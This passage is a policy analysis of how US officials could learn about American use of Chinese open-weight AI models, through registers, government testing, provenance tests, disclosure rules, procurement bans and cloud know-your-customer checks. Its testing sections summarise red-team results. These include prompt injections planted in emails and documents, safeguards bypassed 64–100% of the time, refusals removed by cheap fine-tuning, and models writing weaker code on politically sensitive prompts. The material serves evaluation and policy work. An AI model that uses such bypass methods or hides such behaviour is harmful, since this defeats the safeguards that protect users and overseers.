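Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name. The committees say its use of a Moonshot base model "became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model". They cite Anysphere's technical report, among other sources, for the connection.

A programmer at an American bank who used Composer 2 was therefore using a derivative of a Chinese model, and she could not have known this from the product's name. The insurers that buy the fictional Denver company's claims software are in the same position. Composer 2's customers learned where the model came from because one outsider investigated. Outsiders may never investigate less popular products.

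### What a developer's entry would have added

If US law had required Alibaba and Moonshot to register in 2025, and both had filled in every field that McKernon and colleagues propose, officials would have had the companies' accounts of how they trained and tested their models. The filings would not have covered Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges, because those run on American servers and Alibaba never sees them. The optional field for major clients would not have listed Airbnb or DoorDash, because neither is a client of any Chinese developer. Composer 2 would not have appeared under Moonshot's name, because Anysphere made it.

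This could change if Chinese developers start to charge for their weights. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer with such a licence would know its biggest lawful users and could be asked to name them in a register. It would still know nothing about companies that ignored the licence, or about the many users too small to need an agreement.

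### Testing a model without its developer

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 without needing the company's cooperation. Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on the institute's own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API. The model came out on June 16, 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, about three weeks later.

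The staff first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that they had set the model up correctly. They then compared it with leading American models, whose safety filters they had switched off to measure the models' full ability. These are four of the nine sets of scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
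| ExploitBench: building attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: expert-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, and as good at cyberattacks as one from February 2026. The British institute, AISI, also judged it about equal to the February model on narrow cyber tasks.

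Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. On PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private so that developers can't train on it, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no results for cyberattacks, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. A register that collected Z.ai's own test results would therefore have contained a flattering figure for coding and perhaps nothing on the other subjects.

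GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten attack-building tasks without a stated bad purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. CAISI also hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether they would divert the model from its task. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked, a better result than for the other open models, but attacks that CAISI developed specifically for GLM-5.2 sometimes succeeded.

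The joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 later in July was narrower. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, a constraint that probably arose because the weights weren't public yet. Their overall estimate of its cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

They also gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network with about 20 machines to break into, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to NIST, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a real company should be harder to attack.

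### The next model from Z.ai

By September, Z.ai had released a much stronger model, GLM-5.3, after first holding back its weights over safety concerns. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly given this reason before. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

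CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open model so far. Twelve days later, Anthropic researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in such findings, but others also rate the model highly. The security firm Irregular set it 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

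People with the weights can also remove the safeguards. The House committees cite an estimate that it cost $4,400 to cut GLM-5.3's refusals from about 95% of harmful requests to between 3% and 6%. If Z.ai had described its safeguards in a register, the description could have been accurate for its own API but wrong for altered copies. CAISI's safeguard results for GLM-5.2 have the same limit, because the institute tested only the unaltered model.

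### What testers can't see

CAISI could not have learned from GLM-5.2's answers where Z.ai got its training data, how much computing power it used or who had access to the weights before release. Officials can investigate distillation in other ways, such as by examining the records of the American companies whose models a developer allegedly copied.

Tests don't reveal ties to the state either, but public records can. Z.ai is a listed company, so foreign officials can read its accounts, and CAISI's report gives its 2025 revenue as $105 million. The House committees searched Chinese military procurement records and found a July tender for an army cyber training centre that required DeepSeek's model. In another project, the military asked for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. These records show that the army wants the models, but not that it has any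 say over the developers, since it could download the models as easily as Airbnb did.

Testers can also miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. An ordinary coding test would have missed this because it would not mention such topics. The developer might not know about such a flaw, and would be unlikely to declare it in a register if the flaw were deliberate.

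Testers cannot examine an unreleased model. A register that required notice before release could help, provided the developer wanted to release the model in the United States and answered honestly. The committees say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, CAISI would have no weights to download, and the developers would have no American product to register. Officials would have to rely on intelligence services for information about the best Chinese models.

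### Testing whether one model derives from another

Officials could also check what is inside an American product without asking the company that made it. A company that adapts a base model usually leaves much of its behaviour intact. The computer scientists Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena rely on this in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). Their method needs only the models' answers. To find out whether the Denver company's model derives from Beihu's, a tester would:

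1. Send both models the same set of prompts and record the next word, or piece of a word, that each produces.
2. Calculate the share of prompts on which the two agree.
3. Do the same for the Denver model and several models that have no connection with it. Any two good models will often agree, for instance on how to finish "The capital of France is".
4. Use a standard statistical test to decide whether the Denver model agrees with Beihu's more often than with every unrelated model, by a margin too large to be chance.

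Suppose that over 1,000 prompts the Denver model agrees with Beihu's 62% of the time and with the closest unrelated model 48% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If the true rates were equal, chance would typically produce a difference of about two percentage points. The 14-point difference is more than six times that, so it is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The researchers tested the method on two collections totaling more than 600 models. When it identified one model as derived from another, it was right 90% to 95% of the time, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. Those are good results for a test that needs no cooperation, but a regulator would face harder conditions. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 700 times as many. A product may also give its model hidden instructions or send different questions to different models, and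 either would make the comparison less reliable. Officials would also need a list of suspected base models to compare against. If derived models were rarer among American products than in the researchers' collections, a larger share of the positive results would be false alarms.

Distillation complicates the result further, because a model trained on another model's outputs might answer similarly without containing any of the original's weights.

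Officials who had both sets of weights could get stronger evidence by using the methods in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Developers normally begin training from random numbers, so two models that different companies trained from scratch should have no matching patterns in their weights. If the patterns do match, the models almost certainly share an ancestor. But the Denver company has no reason to publish its weights, and officials would need its consent or a court order to examine them.

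The answers-only test would be most useful for choosing which companies to question. CAISI could run it on the hundred most popular American AI products, and officials could then write to the companies whose products gave suspicious results. Investigators would at least not have to wait for a chief executive's remark or a founder's post.

### Making users and sellers disclose

The Trump administration has considered requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Reuters reported this on November 18, 2026, two days before the House report came out, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed a rule that would make a company like Airbnb post the information on its website. Reuters' sources said the aim was to discourage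 reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

Such a rule would have worked well for Composer 2. Anysphere is an American company, it knew which model it had started from, and a court could fine it for hiding this. The public would have learned less about Airbnb, whose chief executive had already talked about Qwen. A website notice naming Qwen would not reveal the 80,000 exchanges a day unless the rule also required usage figures.

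Officials would have to decide what counts as use. DoorDash set its threshold at $5,000 in running costs, and a different figure would have changed its count of model families. Officials would also have to decide how far down the supply chain the duty to disclose goes. If a bank's programmers write code with Composer 2, the bank is arguably using a Chinese model, but it can disclose this only if Anysphere has told it.

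Shaming companies for using Chinese models also conflicts somewhat with learning how they use them. A company that expects bad publicity has a reason to define its use as narrowly as the rule allows and to ask its suppliers few questions. It might give fuller answers in a confidential filing to the Commerce Department, but customers wouldn't see that filing, so it would discourage use less. The administration's idea seems better suited to reducing the use of Chinese models than to measuring it.

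The House committees propose two measures that would deal with the supply chain. One is a common standard for recording where a model comes from. The other is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Software companies already produce similar lists of the components in their programs, so that customers can find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An industry analyst named Gogia, quoted on longform.social, would include the base model's origin, the later versions built from it, the training data and the country where the model runs. The Denver company's list might look like this:

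| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | Beihu's latest open model, downloaded in October |
| Developer and country | Beihu, China |
| Changes | Further training by the Denver company on 200,000 old insurance claims |
| Where it runs | A data centre in Virginia |

With this list, the insurers would know what they were buying, and their regulator could ask them for the list. Gogia adds that companies must keep such lists updated, because a supplier can change the model inside a product without the customer buying anything new. The list would be only as accurate as the Denver company's knowledge. If the company had started from one of the 100,000 Qwen derivatives, it would have to rely on whatever a stranger had written about that model's history. But officials could check some entries with a derivation test, and the company would have assets and a reputation to lose if it lied.

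Criminals would not supply information for any list. The committees describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Neither the developer's registration nor a disclosure duty on companies would have identified the attacker.

### Keeping Chinese models out of government work

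The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and from contractors' work for the government, with a narrow process for waivers. The ban would also cover high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists these among 12 recommendations, which also include systematic testing of Chinese models and an American programme to build open ones.

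Congress has used procurement in this way before. Section 889 of the defence act it passed in 2018 restricts federal purchases of Huawei and ZTE equipment and federal contracts with companies that use it. Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry and tell the government whether they use any. Under a similar rule for models, the Denver company would have to find out and declare which model its software ran on if it wanted to sell to a federal agency. No register of foreign developers would record that information, and the government could get it without contacting Beihu.

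It would learn this only about companies that want federal business, though that group is large. The committees' proposal, as Smalley describes it, covers the work done under federal contracts, so a contractor could presumably keep using Qwen for its other customers. Section 889, by contrast, can disqualify a company for using the equipment anywhere in its business. A rule that broad would probably push many companies to drop Chinese models completely and would cost them much more.

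A ban could also hurt security in some cases. After a break-in, a power company might want to use a model like GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face's staff did that summer after a closed American model refused to help. Fasano and colleagues criticize GLM-5.3's safeguards but acknowledge that its abilities can also help defenders. CAISI also has to run Chinese models on federal systems to test them. Federal waivers are often too slow for an emergency, so the waiver process would have to be faster.

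### Objections to a duty on users

Chinese critics see the whole effort as political. Global Times, a state newspaper, interviewed experts about the DoorDash letter, who said that Washington was worried about losing its technological lead and that its actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The House report offers some support for the point about costs. In the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, has narrowed but not closed that gap.

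Supporters of disclosure can reply that companies would still be allowed to use the models they list. That answer works better for a confidential bill of materials than for the administration's idea, which is meant to make companies reconsider using them. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, thinks companies need that pressure. He told Smalley that firms driven by cost will "as always, ignore security and safety issues".

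A more specific objection is that Airbnb's way of using Qwen already removes the most obvious danger. The committees accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Someone who reads only that a company "uses Chinese AI" may assume that her messages go to Hangzhou, so a fair notice would say where the model runs. Other risks, such as insecure code or politically slanted answers, would still be reasons to disclose, but they matter more for a coding tool than for a chatbot that helps guests find their door code.

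### Free speech and the right to download

The First Amendment limits what the government can make companies say. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a rule that required meat labels to name the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. A year later the same court struck down part of a rule on minerals from central African war zones. The rule made some companies state on their websites that their products had not been found to be "conflict free", and the court held that this forced them to take part in the government's condemnation. A notice with the words "This service uses Qwen, a model made by Alibaba in China" looks more like the meat label. A notice that called Qwen a security risk would be more likely to be struck down. A neutral notice might be too, if officials kept describing it as a way to shame companies.

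A ban on publishing or downloading weights would raise harder questions because American courts have treated computer code as speech in some circumstances. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order that stopped a website from posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did.

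No appeals court appears to have decided how these cases apply to model weights. The government could argue that weights are further from speech than source code, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the author thinks. Researchers might answer that they study and alter weights to understand how models work, and share the results as weights. Even if weights are speech, *Corley* suggests that a rule against models above a certain ability to build cyberattacks would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a rule against Chinese models in general.

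Beihu is a foreign company operating abroad, so it probably has no First Amendment rights. But Americans have a right to receive ideas from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from foreign countries until the addressee returned a card asking for it. If the student in Ohio had to register with the government before she could download Beihu's weights, her lawyers would cite that case.

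The government's best recent precedent is the Supreme Court's January 2025 TikTok decision, which upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. The court accepted the government's concern that China could obtain the data TikTok collected on 170 million American users. The same argument could support restrictions on Beihu's own app, but it is a weak argument for restricting downloaded weights, because someone who runs Beihu's model in Virginia sends no data to Beihu.

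Existing statutes are also poorly suited to restricting downloaded models. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to the company but doesn't forbid them to download its models. The president can restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, one of the options officials raised after Kimi K3. But the emergency-powers law exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's measures against TikTok. Companies that wanted to keep using Chinese weights would probably argue that the exemption covers the weights too.

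Even if a ban on downloads survived in court, people could keep using existing copies unless Congress also made it illegal to run them. DoorDash, with its lawyers and shareholders, would very likely obey such a law, but the government would have no practical way to know whether the student in Ohio did.

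## Cloud resellers, shell companies and proxy accounts

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. If Beihu rents them, a cloud firm has to open an account for it and bill it. Under a know-your-customer rule, a government could then learn about Beihu from the cloud firm even if Beihu never filed anything. But the account may be in the name of a subsidiary, a reseller or another company that passes the capacity on. Similar firms can also stand between Beihu and the people who use its model.

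### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large AI models on their machines. This plan was separate from the reporting rule for American developers it proposed later that year. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that the same duties would apply to foreign resellers, which buy computing capacity from an American firm and sell it on. The Commerce Secretary could exempt some firms and restrict or forbid service to customers from certain countries.

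Suppose Beihu rented chips in Virginia through a reseller in Singapore. Each firm would have had its own duties:

- The cloud firm in Virginia would keep a programme for identifying customers and, as Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* notes, make sure that the reseller had one too.
- The reseller would verify Beihu's identity. It could adopt the cloud firm's programme for this, according to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, which expected foreign customers to face questions about who owned them and how they used the service.
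- Either firm would have to tell the Commerce Department if it knew that Beihu was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. JD Supra's *Deadline to Comment on Proposed Rules* gives the minimum contents of such a report as the foreigner's identity and information about the training run.

Beihu would have filed nothing itself. The cloud firm would have had to report only what it knew, which might have been very little, because only the reseller had dealt with Beihu. It was also unclear which models would count. The definition could have covered every sufficiently large model, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, and the Secretary was to set the technical limits later.

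The cloud industry objected that the rule would affect far more people than its intended targets. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that a provider can't reliably identify its foreign customers without collecting identity data from every customer, including Americans. It feared that the broad definition of a cloud service could cover blogging platforms. It also wanted safe harbours, which protect firms from punishment if they follow specified steps. The proposal had none, and violations could bring substantial civil and criminal penalties, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*.

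The point about American customers seems right. A Virginia firm with a million small accounts would have had to check all of them to find the few foreigners who might train a large model.

The department doesn't appear to have finalised the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and a search in early December 2026 found nothing newer. President Trump later revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, which was about AI. The other, which he issued in January 2021, deals with foreign hackers who use American cloud services and could probably still support the customer checks.

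### How Alibaba rented chips in Southeast Asia

American export law used to treat buying a chip and renting one very differently. In guidance from May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is (BIS, 2026). The bureau told Quartz (2026) that this requirement dated from 2023. But in a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, the bureau had said that the export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. So if Beihu had a subsidiary in Singapore, a supplier would have needed a licence to sell it the chips, but a Malaysian cloud firm could have rented it the same chips without one.

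Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to a Reuters source quoted in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). The money went to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and to other firms.

Reuters also reviewed internal Megaspeed records from 2024 and 2025, which cover about $13.3 billion in contracts, deposits, loans and other entries, some of which overlap (The Straits Times, *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals*, 2026). Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, under an agreement with Apex that runs to March 2028.

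Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered much of its equipment from Aivres Systems, a Californian company with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL.

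Corporate filings showed that Apex had a claim on Speedmatrix's assets, and in November 2026 *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) described how the financing ran through the two companies' local units. Ordinary company registers could therefore reveal part of the arrangement to someone who already knew which names to look up, but they could not show who was using the machines. Even with Megaspeed's internal records, Reuters could not establish who ultimately used all the equipment, which deals went ahead or whether anyone had obtained the licences that some of the deals may have required.

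Nvidia's own vetting doesn't seem to have been very demanding. A Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), reported that Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of being created in 2023. Reuters reported instead that the company dates from 2015, took its present name in March 2023 and became an Nvidia cloud partner that November. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, Megaspeed had Nvidia's approval within a year of taking that name.

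The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. On November 23, 2026, the department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on its Entity List, citing a risk that they would divert chips.

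Nobody has established that Megaspeed broke the rules, and it describes its business as lawful. Alibaba called the listing of Apex an error because the company "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". Alibaba's denial doesn't cover renting, which the export rules had generally allowed.

The listing also had effects in Malaysia. Tan reported that the government planned to advise every data centre operator not to host or serve the seven companies, and one operator, DayOne, dropped Speedmatrix (Malaysiakini, *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*, 2026). But the advice covers only the listed companies, so a newly formed company could lease the same space until someone linked it to them.

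### The rule on data centres with Chinese customers

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of the gap between buying and renting chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to align controls on remote access with those on shipping chips. The rule narrows the old exemption for cloud services but does not abolish it, according to a November alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

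The licence requirement applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Under US export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that such use is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate refusal to find out.

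Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, would reach the threshold. Speedmatrix's records list 2,362 H100 servers for $578 million, and at that price 95 servers would cost about $23 million.

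If those 95 servers trained a model all year at 40% of their maximum speed, a common rate, they would carry out almost 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. A developer training such a model in less than a year would therefore usually need to rent enough chips to trigger the rule. Data centres that operate as a linked system count together.

Applied to the firms in Megaspeed's records, the rule would probably work like this:

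| Firm | Role | Duty under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aivres, California | Sold the servers | Needs a licence if it knows they will supply a Chinese customer above the threshold |
| Speedmatrix, Malaysia | Bought and ran them | Needs a licence if it later starts supplying such a customer |
| YTL, Malaysia | Leased out the data centre | Unclear, since it provides the building and not the chips |
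| Apex, Singapore | Rented the capacity | None as a customer, but suppliers must trace its parent |
| Alibaba, Hangzhou | Owns Apex | None |

The rule covers changes of use, so buying the chips for another purpose did not exempt Speedmatrix. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies even to an owner who took no part in the original sale.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Under the vaguer May guidance, "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using their chips for the time being, but Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance didn't define the term. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

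The test of control is simpler than those in the foreign-agent laws. The rule depends on where a company's ultimate parent is based, not on state control, so Beihu would be covered even if it were wholly private. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule as requiring checks on customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the countries concerned.

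A company can move its headquarters, though. Chinese companies already set up offices in Singapore, partly to reduce their exposure to tensions between China and the United States. If Beihu's founders created a new parent company there and ran the business from it, suppliers might have to decide whether the headquarters had really moved, probably relying on little more than Beihu's own documents.

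### What a chip licence would add to a developer's filing

A licence application for chips that would serve Beihu should identify the data centre that would hold them, the number of chips and the company behind the customer, and American officials would normally have these details before the chips were shipped. A developer's filing under the proposal by McKernon and colleagues would give total computing power and describe the hardware only in general terms, and it would come from Beihu alone.

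Officials could check the training runs a developer declares against the computing power it rents. About 8,000 H100s, running for a year at the same 40% rate, can carry out 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American laws on frontier developers. If Beihu had rented that many for a year and declared a training run of only 10²⁵ operations, officials could ask how it had used the rest of that capacity. Beihu might have a good answer, such as that it used most of the chips to answer customers' questions or to run experiments it later abandoned.

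The licence would not show which model Beihu had trained, what data it had used, or how the model performed in tests. It would also omit any chips Beihu had in China. The rule controls exports and transfers abroad, so it probably doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States. If Beihu rented from the cloud firm in Virginia, the relevant rule would be the customer checks proposed in 2024, which are not in force.

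Commerce has also made customer checks a condition of selling chips to China. Since January 2026, exporters have been able to request case-by-case review of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists know-your-customer and remote-access safeguards among the requirements. A Chinese data centre that wants these chips may therefore have to find out more about its customers than a cloud firm in the United States does.

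### Who would register when a cloud firm hosts the model

When Beihu sells its model instead of buying computing power, the useful information moves to the firms that serve it. Suppose the model runs on a host in Singapore, which sells access to a reseller in Texas, which supplies the software company in Denver. A register could place the duty on any of them, with different results:

| Registrant | What it could report | What it might not know | Could the US enforce the duty? |
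| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beihu | Training and test results | Which hosts took its free weights | Hardly |
| Host in Singapore | The version it runs and the number of requests | Who buys from its resellers | Only if it has American business or assets |
| Reseller in Texas | Its customers and what they spend | Whether the host really runs the version it advertises | Yes |
| Company in Denver | The products it builds on the model | How Beihu trained the model | Yes |

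If the host were in Virginia, it would be the best firm to register, because it would know which weights it had loaded and how heavily customers used them, and a court could fine it for a false entry. Microsoft, which has offered DeepSeek's models through Azure, could file this kind of report without asking DeepSeek for information. If the host were in Singapore, the first firm an American court could easily reach would be the reseller in Texas, so the law would have to make the reseller register and get the remaining details from the host by contract. The 2024 proposal used contracts similarly but in the opposite direction, by making American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks.

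A host of free weights usually has no contract with the developer, so the duty could not depend on one the way RM Broadcasting's duty under FARA did. A law would have to apply to the act of offering the model to customers.

It would also have to separate two services that cloud firms sell. The first is access to a ready-made model through an API, where the firm knows which model it is providing. The second is machine rental, where the customer chooses what software to install. The 2024 proposal mainly concerned machine rental, since its definition covered services on which customers can run software that isn't "predefined". If the Denver company rents a machine in Virginia and loads Beihu's weights onto it, the cloud firm may not know that it is hosting a Chinese model. It could find out only by inspecting the machine, which could expose the 200,000 insurance claims that the Denver company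 also keeps there.

For that reason, a sensible host register would probably cover only firms that offer a named model to others. It would miss machines that companies rent for their own use, which might include those Airbnb uses to run Qwen. A bill of materials or a disclosure duty on the company itself would be a better way to learn about such uses.

The host, the reseller and the Denver company could all report the same million requests, so officials might count them three times. They would get a more accurate total if only hosts reported volume and the firms further down the chain reported what they used the model for.

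### False accounts and distillation

American AI companies have been trying to identify foreign customers to keep competitors from copying their models. The results suggest that account checks are easy to get around. In an advisory issued on September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists the six accused companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

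According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory alleges the companies routed millions of requests through different accounts and platforms. The House committees that investigated Airbnb also say federal investigations found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts (House Homeland Security Committee).

Moonshot had denied the earlier accusation about Kimi K3. A search in early December found no public reply to the September advisory from any of the six. The detailed figures come from American developers, which compete with the accused companies and want the government to act. Still, three of them reported attacks of this kind in February 2026, and it would be surprising if all three had invented the problem.

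According to Lawfare, Anthropic said Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An ordinary programmer could easily reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to notice. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries. These are only the cases the companies discovered, so nobody can calculate what share of false accounts the checks stopped.

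Checking a name when an account opens would help only if the name were genuine and belonged to the real user. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* reports that Google's security researchers instead advised companies that sell access to models to watch for patterns in the requests. A thousand accounts that send variations of the same question may belong to one customer, even if each has a different name and a valid credit card. But a company sees only its own traffic, and a customer can spread requests across several companies.

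The White House responded to this in a memo on April 23, 2026, promising to promote information sharing among American developers and help them detect unauthorised copying (Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026)). A House bill proposed that month by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, would go further by directing the government to identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly copy American models and to consider sanctions against them. Like an Australian transparency notice, such a list would not need the companies' cooperation. Officials would need good evidence, however, because a falsely accused company could lose much of its foreign business.

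### Checking customers instead of developers

Large chip rentals are much easier to trace than chatbot accounts. A customer can open thousands of accounts under invented names, but it can't easily hide a 96-megawatt data centre, a seven-year lease and deposits worth billions of dollars. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed within about a year of the company becoming an Nvidia partner. Adding it to the Entity List took two more years, longer than most frontier models remain among the most capable. The investigation itself probably accounted for some of that delay. Singapore, which conducted its own inquiry, said the United States had given it only "limited" help despite repeated requests.

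So a government would probably learn more about computing power from a know-your-customer duty than from a register of developers, provided the duty covered the right companies. A duty on three or four large American cloud companies would not have covered Megaspeed, a newcomer that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Malaysia alone has 55 operating data centres, according to a caption published with Tan's article. Far fewer companies make the chips and assemble the servers, and the November rule sensibly starts with them.

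How much privacy customers lose depends on how large a customer must be to trigger the check. If a cloud firm had to verify only customers who rented at least the equivalent of 760 H100s, it would ask for documents from companies with very large budgets, and students would not be affected. This would answer most of i2Coalition's objection to the 2024 proposal.

The same threshold would be useless against distillation, because accounts with 670 exchanges look like ordinary accounts. To find them by identity alone, AI companies would have to ask every user for official documents and store millions of copies, which would attract thieves. Monitoring requests for signs of copying is less intrusive in that users don't have to show a passport, but it requires companies to analyse what their customers write. A government that wanted a general know-your-customer rule for chatbots would have to justify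 either document checks or monitoring for hundreds of millions of people to catch a handful of companies.

If Commerce refuses the licences, a few suppliers and landlords will lose substantial business and have to find other customers. The six largest orders with Aivres in Megaspeed's records total about $2.5 billion, though Reuters couldn't confirm that all of them went through. YTL's lease with Megaspeed was worth $897 million over seven years.

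The November rule also burdens companies that have no Chinese customers. It requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts qualifying recipients with an American headquarters or parent, whose purchases the exporter only has to report. A Malaysian cloud firm with only Malaysian customers must therefore wait for a licence, while an American competitor operating in Malaysia may not have to. The rule is open for public comment until January 19, 2027, and many comments seem likely to address this difference.

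## China's filing system and the cost of divided markets

China has required companies to register some algorithms since 2022 and generative AI services since 2023. Its market has almost no foreign chatbots. Registration is only one of several reasons for this, so China only partly supports the fear that registering foreign developers would divide markets.

### How filing came to mean permission

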